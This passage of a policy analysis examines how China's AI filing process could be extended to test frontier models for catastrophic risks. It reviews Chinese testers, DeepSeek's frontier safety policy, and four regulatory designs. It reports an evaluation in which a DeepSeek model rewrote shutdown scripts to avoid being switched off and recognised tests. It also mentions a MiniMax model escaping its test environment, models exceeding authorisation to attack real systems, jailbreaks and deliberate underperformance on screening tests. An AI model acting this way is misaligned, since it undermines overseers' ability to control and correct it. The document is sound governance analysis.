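WG9's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has run some of China's most extensive frontier tests. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, CNCERT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results.

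The priorities that TC260 published four days later are more conventional: the grading of AI applications, the maturity of security capabilities, AI services that imitate people, agent safety, guardrails and data protection. Work on agents could produce tests for loss of control, but none of the priorities would obviously lead to a test for biological misuse.

AI Safety in China expected that WG9 might start by revising TC260's plan for future standards. The existing plan dates from January 2025 and follows Framework 1.0. A revised plan would be an early sign of whether TC260 intends to turn its warnings about weapons and loss of control into tests.

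### Researchers who have tested for frontier risks

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. A roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models accompanied it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the findings resembled those of Western laboratories.

The methods were similar too. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the laboratory used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Chinese researchers had previously done little work on risks such as strategic deception and the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers called the assessment a significant step forward but considered Chinese evaluation work far less mature than British and American work.

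The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) does not seem equipped to carry out such tests. Its founders launched it in February 2025, around the AI summit in Paris, and presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that its main function was to represent China abroad, and that it did not seem set up to test frontier models. AI Frontiers reported that in 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. The Asia Society's 2026 analysis still describes it as a network that does no testing.

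Singer and colleagues list CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as CnAISDA members that test AI models. Their evaluations cover subjects as different as content that the government considers harmful to China's image and advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of this work are sometimes unclear. CnAISDA could put the CAC in touch with suitable testers, but it would need staff and money to do the testing itself.

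Concordia AI, whose platform has tracked the risks of Chinese and foreign models since 2025, has come closest to running the kind of test that filing would need. DeepSeek commissioned it to evaluate one model, and the resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), appeared in November. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on them.

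The assessment covered cyberattack, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best proprietary and open-weight models in all five areas. The model could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks and might help with tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting.

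The model's safeguards were weaker. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases without extra guardrails, and in 12 percent with them. Concordia urges caution about the shutdown results because the model often identified the scenario as a test.

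This is good evidence that a Chinese organisation can test for all the main catastrophic risks, and that a leading developer will let it publish unflattering results. But Concordia had only "black-box" access, meaning that it sent inputs to the model through an API and recorded the outputs. So it could not remove the model's trained refusals, which someone with the weights could do.

The results probably also came too late to affect the launch. The "0813" in the model's name suggests a version from 13 August, and Concordia published on 26 November, 15 weeks later. DeepSeek may have seen the results earlier, but it was not required to wait for them.

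### The gap between expertise and authority

The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States: the people who know most about testing models often lack regulatory or political power, while the agencies with power lack the skills to evaluate frontier models. CAISI, the US government's main tester of AI models, relies on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a release. In China, the Asia Society names eight bodies with a stake in the subject, including the police, the intelligence service and the military, but finds no "clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

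The evidence on Chinese bodies largely supports this. But the gap may be easier to close for filing than the Asia Society's analysis implies, because that analysis is about diplomacy. The Asia Society argues that to negotiate with Washington, Beijing needs to combine technical skill, national-security authority, industrial policy, diplomatic coordination and access to top leaders. A filing test needs only a competent tester and an official who will act on the results. The CAC could commission Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT to examine a model, and withhold acceptance of the filing if they found a serious problem.

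Some of the necessary connections already exist. WG9 brings people from the main testing bodies together with people from public security and cybersecurity, under a committee that the CAC guides. CAICT belongs to another ministry, which might not want to give the CAC more influence over the AI industry. But CAICT and the CAC already work together on WG9's standards.

Expertise may be a bigger problem than the Asia Society's phrase suggests. Chinese testers have published respectable work on cyberattacks, models' knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the behaviour of agents, but much less on whether a model would help a real person do dangerous laboratory work. Concordia's account of its methods for DeepSeek lists benchmarks, red-teaming and checks on the evaluation logs, but no trial with volunteers.

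The Asia Society also says that China's technical institutions do not appear to have relationships with biosecurity bodies like CAISI's, or channels through the police system for testing models under classified conditions. Outsiders would have trouble seeing such a channel if it existed, so this is weak evidence that there is none. But if the Asia Society is right, ordering the CAC to use outside testers would leave the most dangerous biological questions unanswered. The government could issue that order in a day, but building a team that understands both frontier models and dangerous pathogens would take much longer.

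### What developers test themselves

The companies that train the models have much of the expertise needed to test them. They also have full access and can start testing early without anyone's permission. The CAC could in principle ask them to run dangerous-capability evaluations and submit the results, as they already do with content tests.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026, citing Reuters).

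| SemiAnalysis's finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result that matches the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, published at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The count includes every release since 2021, so many of the models were probably too weak or too specialised to need a test for catastrophic risk. A count of only the strongest models from 2026 would be better evidence of current practice.

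The companies could also have tested privately, as the China Economic Review's report acknowledges. In many cases they must have, because any model that went through filing took the content tests, whose results stay between the provider and the regulator. Tests for catastrophic risks are harder to know about. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of frontier risks without publishing it. They could not establish the evaluation's scope or timing.

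According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the documentation for DeepSeek's later V3.2 model did not mention any safety tests before deployment, though the company might have run tests without disclosing them. Chinese rules gave it little reason to disclose them. In an interview cited by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

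Unpublished tests would be less of a problem for the CAC than for the public, because the CAC can ask providers for them during filing. But the CAC would need someone who could tell a thorough evaluation from a weak one.

#### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a summary of a frontier safety policy on 3 December 2026. Such a policy commits a developer to test for named dangers and to act when a model crosses a threshold. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

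DeepSeek will evaluate what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). It will assess the release of weights separately from its website and API. For every model intended for open release, it will run tests without the guardrails of its online service, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

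This is a better test of an open-weight release than any test in the filing process. DeepSeek then sorts the model into one of three tiers for each area of risk, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

| Tier | Capability in the area of risk | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest current open-weight models | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
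| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled channels | Further analysis against risk "red lines", safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above those frontier models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

If DeepSeek finds the risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary.

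The tiers are an awkward basis for regulation because they depend on what other companies have released. Based on Concordia's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 would probably fall into L1, because stronger open-weight models exist in every area Concordia tested. DeepSeek could then publish a model like this without the red-line analysis, even if jailbreaks easily defeated its safeguards.

DeepSeek's rule has a reasonable argument behind it, since one more weak model adds little danger if an attacker can already download a more capable one. But if a less careful company published a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen, the rule would put slightly weaker models in DeepSeek's lowest tier. They would still have to go through DeepSeek's ordinary safety assessment, which might catch the problem. A regulator would do better to apply a fixed limit to every model, whatever was already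 available.

DeepSeek also decides for itself whether it has met its conditions, and accounts of the policy describe no role for the CAC. 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Their record on earlier promises is not encouraging. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments similar to those developers made at an international summit in Seoul. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

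Ma reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since also announced restrictions meant to curb misuse. If more developers write policies like DeepSeek's, the CAC could ask for the evidence behind each decision. Reviewing that evidence would take fewer government specialists than repeating every test.

### What a frontier test would need

#### Staff

A testing team needs biologists, chemists, engineers, security researchers who can recognise a working attack, and someone to decide whether the results are bad enough to delay a launch.

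China's pool of researchers is growing. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities. Someone who can write a good paper on deception in language models could probably learn to test a commercial model, but the number of papers is only a rough guide to how many people could do this work full time and to a deadline.

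These specialists could not examine every model. The 857 releases SemiAnalysis counted come to about 150 a year, from nine companies alone. If provincial offices used knowledge tests to clear the weaker models, a central team might have a few dozen strong ones left to examine each year, depending on where the CAC set the cutoff and how it treated upgrades.

#### Secure access

The test accounts that officials receive through filing would not be enough for a frontier test. Testers would need deeper access to the model, its logs and the computing power to run it. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, testers would also need to retrain the model as an attacker might.

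Giving testers this much access is itself risky. A provincial office that held copies of unreleased models would attract thieves, and a model could also escape, as MiniMax's M4 did when it broke out of its developer's test environment. It would probably be safer for testers to work inside the developer's own secure facilities, or for one national laboratory with isolated networks to do all the testing. The developer would also have to trust outside testers with its most valuable asset, and some of the candidates work with its competitors.

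#### Classified biology

Good test questions about pathogens are hazardous, and so is the knowledge needed to mark the answers. To judge whether a model has given someone the missing step in making a pathogen more transmissible, the tester has to know that step.

The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear weapons. The Asia Society reports that since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. They also worked with Anthropic to build classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear questions, which gave Anthropic a usable safeguard based on secret expertise.

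The Chinese government could set up something similar for biology. It would need biologists with security clearance, a secure place to run the model and a rule about what the biologists could tell the CAC. They could report only a grade and keep the questions secret, but the CAC would then have to trust a result its own staff could not check.

#### Time

Providers in Beijing now take about two months on average to complete filing. That is long enough for benchmarks and some expert red-teaming, if the testers have their tools ready. A trial with volunteers could easily take longer. Testers could save time by starting before the developer finishes training, but they would have to repeat some of the work on the final model.

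Developers often change a model's safeguards shortly before launch. The UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports. OpenAI had fixed a problem and said its own external testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not verify this. The institute has far more experience of these tests than the CAC, but it has no power to make OpenAI wait. The CAC could make a Chinese company wait by withholding its acceptance until the testers had examined the version to be released.

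## Ways of adding catastrophic risks to filing

Collin Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher who has written a book on the Chinese AI market, argued in Compliance Week in August 2026 that China could control its most dangerous models by adding very little to filing. The argument has five premises.

1. China already has a release gate. Under Article 17, the government decides what evidence a company must produce, the company assembles it, and the product launches after clearing the gate.
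2. The gate can take new tests. Moving from content to capabilities "requires no new legal theory, only new standards" on what triggers a review and what evidence developers file.
3. The additions are few. Developers would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities, face stricter controls when they retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and accept conditions on who may use it.
4. Beijing usually extends the rules it has. In 2025, for example, it added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law instead of passing a separate AI law.
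5. The state has begun to treat AI as a strategic asset. In the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models.

Hogue-Spears expects a Chinese model as capable as Mythos to go first to government agencies and trusted institutions for controlled testing. Customers would then get access through monitored APIs, and the public would get a reduced version later.

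The first premise is largely right, but filing covers services, so it does not control the publication of model weights, which Hogue-Spears calls the hardest decision Beijing would face. The second premise is legally plausible, because TC260 has already rewritten the tests once without any change to Article 17. But even if only new standards are needed, most of the work remains. Someone would have to choose the thresholds, design tests that measure capabilities and find people to run them.

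The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. TC260 extended the filing standard in 2025 but left out the 2024 sentence on weapons and self-replication. The fifth premise may not hold, because a government can want to keep its best models from foreigners without wanting to test them for biological misuse.

MiniMax's restricted release of M4 in December came close to what Hogue-Spears had predicted, although the company apparently made that decision itself.

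### The rules on AI companions

The CAC recently applied a security assessment to a harm that has little to do with politics. In April 2026 it and four other agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, on AI services that imitate a person and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, such as virtual partners. The rules prohibit providers from pandering to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) points out that this ban applies to a pattern of behaviour in the system, whatever the content of its messages.

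According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 22 requires a provider to assess its service and send a report to the provincial internet office in five situations:

- it launches a companion service or adds companion features to an existing one;
- new technology significantly changes the service;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
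- there are risks that may affect national security or the public interest;
- other circumstances specified by the authorities arise.

Provincial offices and the CAC can also order an assessment at any time, according to a Japanese translation of the final text by the law firm City-Yuwa.

Article 23 lists eight things to review: the provider's safety measures, its handling of training data, its response to users in extreme distress, the number and ages of users and how long they spend on the service, protections for children and the elderly, complaints, the correction of serious problems, and anything else that deserves attention. A frontier assessment could reuse the items on safety measures, training data and correcting problems almost word for word, but the others concern the people using the service.

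The precedent shows that the CAC can start regulating a new kind of harm quickly. The final rules took effect seven months after the December 2025 draft and did not require a new statute. They led Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to give up popular features in a market worth roughly 50 billion yuan a year. Roeingh reports that Alibaba's Qianwen closed its companion service on the day the rules took effect, and that ByteDance's Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, gave its users three months to move their data to a sister app. Tencent's Yuanbao had closed its service two weeks earlier.

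The assessment is weaker evidence that the CAC could test for catastrophic risks. None of its eight items requires a dangerous-capability evaluation. Providers assess themselves, and provincial offices review the reports in writing once a year. The rules don't require an official to approve the report before launch, although app stores must check that an assessment exists before they list an app. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the Chinese legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin propose adding a risk test before launch, which suggests that they don't regard the present assessment as one.

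The CAC also softened the rules between the draft and the final version. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the CAC narrowed the scope to "continuous emotional interaction" and dropped a requirement for a human to take over the conversation in situations such as a user having suicidal thoughts. Protections for children, however, became stricter. Parents can see emotional dependence in teenagers and complain about it, whereas no one has yet died because a Chinese chatbot explained how to grow a virus, so developers might find it easier to weaken a rule against that kind of danger.

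The maximum fine under the companion rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only when someone has been harmed. A frontier developer would barely notice that, but it would care about losing its service.

### Four designs

The authorities could add catastrophic risks to filing in at least four ways, which differ mainly in how much new law they would require and how many models they would cover.

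| Design | Legal instrument | Trigger | Test | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New risk items | Revised filing standard | Any filing | Refusals, jailbreaks and knowledge questions | The CAC withholds acceptance until the provider retrains the model |
| Frontier tier | New rules from the CAC and other agencies | Training computation or a screening score | Full dangerous-capability evaluation by outside testers | Delay, refusal, or limits on users and on publishing weights |
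| Mandatory frontier safety policies | New filing condition, backed by a standard | A frontier developer files a service | Evaluations against thresholds named in advance | No acceptance, or the safeguards that the policy prescribes |
| National AI law | Statute | Development or release of a powerful model | Set in later rules and standards | Penalties and liability set by statute |

### New risk items in the filing standard

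TC260 could add biological, chemical and cyber misuse to the 31 risks in the filing standard. Providers would write questions on each, and assessors would score the answers much as they do now. Each new risk would need its own pass mark, because a model can fail completely on one subject and still pass under the current averages. TC260 would also have to put the requirement in the main text, since the appendix that lists the risks is only for reference.

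Officials could start asking about catastrophic risks before TC260 revises anything. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), argued in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is not compulsory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies. A provincial office could therefore ask a provider what it has done about the framework's warnings on weapons. The provider would have little reason to refuse, because it needs the same office to advance its filing. But the office would have to decide what counts as a good answer, and another province might decide differently.

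The main objection is that these tests, like the present ones, would miss requests worded as ordinary laboratory work. Customers and officials might still treat the filing number as proof that the model is safe.

A supporter could reply that the tests are cheap and would still catch developers who have done no safety training on these subjects. The tests are worth having for that purpose, provided that the CAC describes the result only as a refusal score. The cost to small companies also looks manageable. A carmaker that fine-tunes an already filed model could rely on the original developer's knowledge tests and repeat only the refusal tests, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals. This design would not cover loss of control, because question banks reveal little about it.

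### A separate tier for frontier models

The second design would leave ordinary filing unchanged and send only the strongest models to a much more demanding evaluation. The CAC and other agencies could create it with joint rules, as they did for AI companions. To cover internal use and publishing weights, the rules would have to apply to model developers as well as providers of public services.

Chinese officials have shown some interest in this. On 29 June 2026 a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better systems for testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that Beijing was preparing to gate model releases. In October, Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, called for stronger independent testing of highly autonomous models before release. 新华网's *AI越界警示* (2026), which Hu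 wrote, also recommends evaluating models again after a major update or when they are given new tools or wider permissions. It reports that some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems in CAICT's tests. Hu is an official at a think tank under a different ministry, so the article does not commit the CAC to anything.

#### Choosing the trigger

TC260 recommended registering systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity in 2024, but it gave no number. The European Union uses a threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers can estimate their total before training starts, using a common rule of thumb:

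training computation ≈ 6 × number of active parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word, and active parameters are those the model uses to process each token. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. If the developer then fine-tuned the model to find software flaws, the extra computation might be too small for the total to exceed the threshold, even if the model's ability to build attacks doubled.

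A capability trigger would catch that model. The developer would run a short set of screening tests in biology, chemistry, cyberattack and autonomous action, and a score near that of human specialists would send the model to full evaluation. But the developer would have a reason not to try hard for a high score. Using both triggers would be sensible, so that either a large training run or a high score would lead to full evaluation. The CAC could also test a few supposedly weak models itself to discourage cheating.

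According to China Briefing, TC260's draft standard for grading AI applications extends beyond conventional cybersecurity to physical safety, influence on people's thinking and ethical harm. The standard could be used to trigger checks for catastrophic risks, but it might miss a frontier model that becomes dangerous before it has an application.

China's 2026 measures on AI ethics review already cover research. They require ethics committees at companies, universities and research institutes to review projects before they proceed. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), three kinds of project also need review by outside experts: highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-sensitive settings, systems that strongly affect people's emotions or health, and models that can shape public opinion.

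A general-purpose model that is good at virology does not clearly belong to any of these. A project can also skip the expert review if it has completed filing and the filing included an ethics review. If the CAC created a frontier tier, it could connect the two systems by requiring ethics committees to report any project likely to cross a threshold to it. The CAC would then learn about a model months before launch.

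#### The problem of immature tests

Sheehan and Singer call the science of measuring AI risks relatively immature, in China and everywhere else. This is a serious objection to a rule that could keep a valuable product off the market, because if testers can't agree on what a score means, officials could block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

The objection has less force against the trigger than against the final decision. A trigger only determines which models get a closer look, so a false alarm means some weeks of testing for the developer. Officials can base the final decision on several kinds of evidence, and can respond to uncertain results with temporary limits instead of a permanent refusal. Immature tests are also a reason to start with a small number of models, and there are too few skilled testers to cover more.

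### One model under both procedures

Suppose a Beijing company trains a general-purpose model that troubleshoots virology experiments better than most specialists, an ability the company did not plan. The model refuses requests that mention weapons but answers the same questions when a user presents them as laboratory problems. The company wants to launch the model as a chatbot and publish its weights on the same day.

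Under the present procedure, the company has no obligations to the CAC while it trains the model. When it prepares to file, it samples its training data for illegal and unhealthy content, and the virology papers pass because they are lawful. It then tests the model on the three question banks. The model answers 97 percent of the risky questions safely, and it refuses 97 percent of the questions it should refuse and only 2 percent of those it should answer. A few questions about terrorism touch on disease, and the model refuses them because they mention an attack.

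A company could follow the filing rules and release a model's weights without anyone testing whether the model can fix a virology experiment. Provincial officials might log in to the chatbot, object to some of its answers about modern history, and require the company to retrain it. About two months after applying, the company would receive its filing number. It could then launch the chatbot and upload the weights on the same day.

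Under the second design, the model crosses the computation threshold, so the company has to notify the CAC before giving anyone outside the company access. The model matches specialists on the biology screening test, which leads to a full evaluation. Testers work on the company's premises with a version that does not refuse requests. Biologists give it faulty protocols, and it finds most of the faults. Volunteers with little training are much better at planning experiments with it than with a search engine. Meanwhile, another team takes two days to get past the safeguards of the version the company intends to launch.

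The CAC now has options besides accepting or rejecting the chatbot outright. It could accept the chatbot once the company adds a separate filter for dangerous biology and the filter survives a second round of attacks. It could also let approved laboratories use the unfiltered model. It would probably have to forbid the company from publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filter.

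The second procedure could still fail. The company might have trained the model with slightly less computation than the threshold and deliberately made it do badly on the screening test. The CAC might not find biologists who are qualified and cleared to judge the answers. The evaluation would also start too late to prevent harm during training, unless the rules required earlier tests. But unlike the present procedure, the second procedure would at least make somebody responsible for checking for catastrophic risks in each of these cases.

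### What the United States did in June 2026

The United States adopted a voluntary version of the second design on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Under the order, developers can give federal agencies up to 30 days of access before release. According to the Asia Society, a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities will determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Like the imagined Chinese tier, the scheme depends on what a model can do rather than how many people use it. It focuses on cyberattacks, so a model that was dangerous only in biology could fall outside it.

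The order does not authorise licensing, but officials had other ways to delay a release. Hogue-Spears recounts that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, then released it broadly after about two weeks of further testing.

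So each country has part of what it would need. American agencies have a capability trigger and better testers, but depend on cooperation or on export powers written for other purposes. The CAC has a routine procedure for withholding acceptance, but no capability test. It couldn't copy the American cyber benchmark, because that is secret. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train towards the test, but also to tell in advance whether a model will qualify.

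### Mandatory frontier safety policies

In the third design, developers would do more of the work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the CAC accept a frontier developer's model only if the developer has a frontier safety policy and the model passes dangerous-capability evaluations. Most of the paper's authors work at Chinese universities.

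A policy of this kind consists of commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". For example, a developer might promise that if a model substantially helps untrained people plan work with dangerous viruses, it will keep the weights private and give biology answers only to verified researchers. The developer makes this promise before it has such a model, so no product launch depends on the decision.

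#### How the policies would fit into filing

Zhang and colleagues propose adding a safety policy to the documents that filing already requires, and a set of evaluations for catastrophic risks to the required tests. In the policy, the developer would name several capability thresholds beyond the current model's level and state what it will do when it reaches them. The evaluations might be the ones that Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed.

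The proposal also connects these policies to China's system for handling emergencies. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the response to any emergency into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each.

| Phase | Possible measures for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Capability thresholds with safeguards planned for each, and a channel for reporting incidents to the authorities |
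| Monitoring and early warning | Regular evaluations, checks for suspicious user requests, and searches of computing clusters for models that have copied themselves |
| Response and rescue | Suspension of public and internal access to a dangerous model |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that look for causes without assigning blame, updated policies and regular drills |

Safety policies mainly serve the first two phases. Presenting them to Chinese officials in these terms would be useful, because officials would recognise the structure and could treat the policies as an extension of emergency planning. TC260's 2025 emergency guideline for generative AI already uses the four phases, has four levels of severity, and covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

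Zhang and colleagues also argue that the numerical pass marks in the filing standard show that regulators are willing to set capability-based standards. That goes too far, because those marks measure forbidden content rather than capabilities. They cite the 2024 sentence on long-term risks as a precedent, but it is a weak one because TC260 never attached a test to it.

#### Who checks the promises

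Developers that write their own thresholds and run their own tests can set the thresholds too high or stop testing before they find anything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-governance can lead to opacity and underreporting. They also note that Anthropic, which published the first such policy in 2023, in February 2026 removed its commitment to pause development because of collective action problems, in which companies find it hard to stop when their competitors continue.

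Competition between developers is an argument for making their safety policies compulsory. If every large Chinese developer had to keep the same kind of promise, none would lose much to a domestic competitor by keeping it, though foreign competitors would remain. The CAC could set minimum thresholds that stay the same when another company releases a stronger model, which would correct the main weakness of DeepSeek's voluntary policy. It could also require outside reviewers to check whether a developer had followed its policy. But government-written thresholds can become rigid and miss dangers that nobody anticipated.

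This design could apply to more than the chatbot being filed, because the developer's policy can cover everything it trains, including internal models and weights that it plans to publish. Lawyers might dispute whether the CAC can use filing to impose duties on activities that the Interim Measures exempt, but a company that needs its next chatbot accepted would be unlikely to object.

#### California's approach

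California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, already requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework of this kind, as Zhang and colleagues describe it. Developers must also report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

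Californian officials do not approve models before launch, so they cannot block a developer with a weak framework, as the CAC could by withholding a filing number. But California's frameworks are public, so journalists, researchers and competitors can compare what a company promised with what it did. In China, only the provider and the regulator see filing documents. If the CAC adopted California's design but kept the frameworks secret, it would lose the outside scrutiny that California relies on heavily, and would have to do more of the checking itself. It could avoid this fairly easily by requiring developers to publish a version without hazardous details.

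### A national AI law

A statute could give these measures a firmer basis and extend them to models that filing does not reach. The State Council has said repeatedly that AI legislation is in preparation. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said China would speed up the legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The plans also include transition periods and regulatory sandboxes to reduce the burden on companies. Wang did not say whether the law would require tests before release.

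#### The scholars' drafts

Two groups of legal scholars have written the most influential drafts of an AI law. One, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), published its first version in 2023. DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment. The other group, centred on CUPL, published its draft in 2024. Article 7 of that draft, in CSET's translation, makes developers, providers and users responsible for the safety of AI products and services. Including developers matters because a company can develop a dangerous model long before it offers a service to anyone.

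Both groups said more about extreme risks in 2026. According to AI Safety in China, one point in the CASS group's outline of a fourth version covers the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models. It would require developers to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Another point extends these duties to agents. The CUPL group published an article rather than a new draft. The article calls for safety standards for frontier technology, warning systems, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks.

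These texts would give a regulator a clear mandate, but someone would still have to write rules like those in the second or third design. The CASS group has published only an outline of its fourth version, and the available summary gives no threshold, test or pass mark. The law would mainly serve to make such rules apply to developers whatever they do with their models, and to attach heavier penalties than agencies can now impose.

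#### A centre for open-source risks

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, have a more specific proposal for open models. AI Safety in China reports that they want a permanent Open Source AI Risk Assessment Center, in which companies, safety experts and regulators would agree on common methods. It would place each model in one of three tiers:

- limited risk, for models with low capability or restricted distribution;
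- medium risk, for models with both peaceful and harmful uses whose distribution developers can still control;
- high risk, for very capable models that would pose a serious threat in the hands of malicious actors.

The proposal addresses the largest gap in filing, because the centre would look at how a model spreads as well as what it can do. A national law could require developers to submit a model before uploading its weights and forbid them to publish any model in the highest tier. Without a duty to submit, the centre would depend on developers to submit models voluntarily.

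Liao and Zhang thought that open models did not yet urgently need regulation, but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that. GLM-5.3 and MiniMax M4, which came out after they published, look like such a jump, at least for cyberattacks.

#### Whether to wait for a statute

A comprehensive law could take years. AI Safety in China reports that two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. The concern about rigidity is a good reason to keep numbers out of the statute, because a computation threshold that makes sense in 2027 may cover hundreds of models by 2029.

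A third group of scholars, at Nanjing University, has suggested a way to avoid this problem. Their 13-page draft of a basic law states principles and leaves the details to agencies, which can revise them more often. Its list of high-risk activities includes those that affect life and safety, and those involving systems that could cause systemic risk through large-scale dissemination or automated decisions. The list does not name biological weapons or escape from human control, so agencies would need to interpret it broadly or ask the drafters to add them.

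Courts may put some pressure on developers in the meantime. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to harm caused by generative AI software. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers. A developer that released a highly autonomous model without testing it might therefore find it harder to deny fault. However, lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

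The CAC could start without waiting for the legislature. It could ask frontier developers for their safety policies and existing test results at their next filing, while TC260 drafts new test items and the agencies work out a frontier tier. Officials would also learn from the first few submissions how capable current models are, which they need to know before setting any threshold.

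## Whether the authorities would use filing for this purpose

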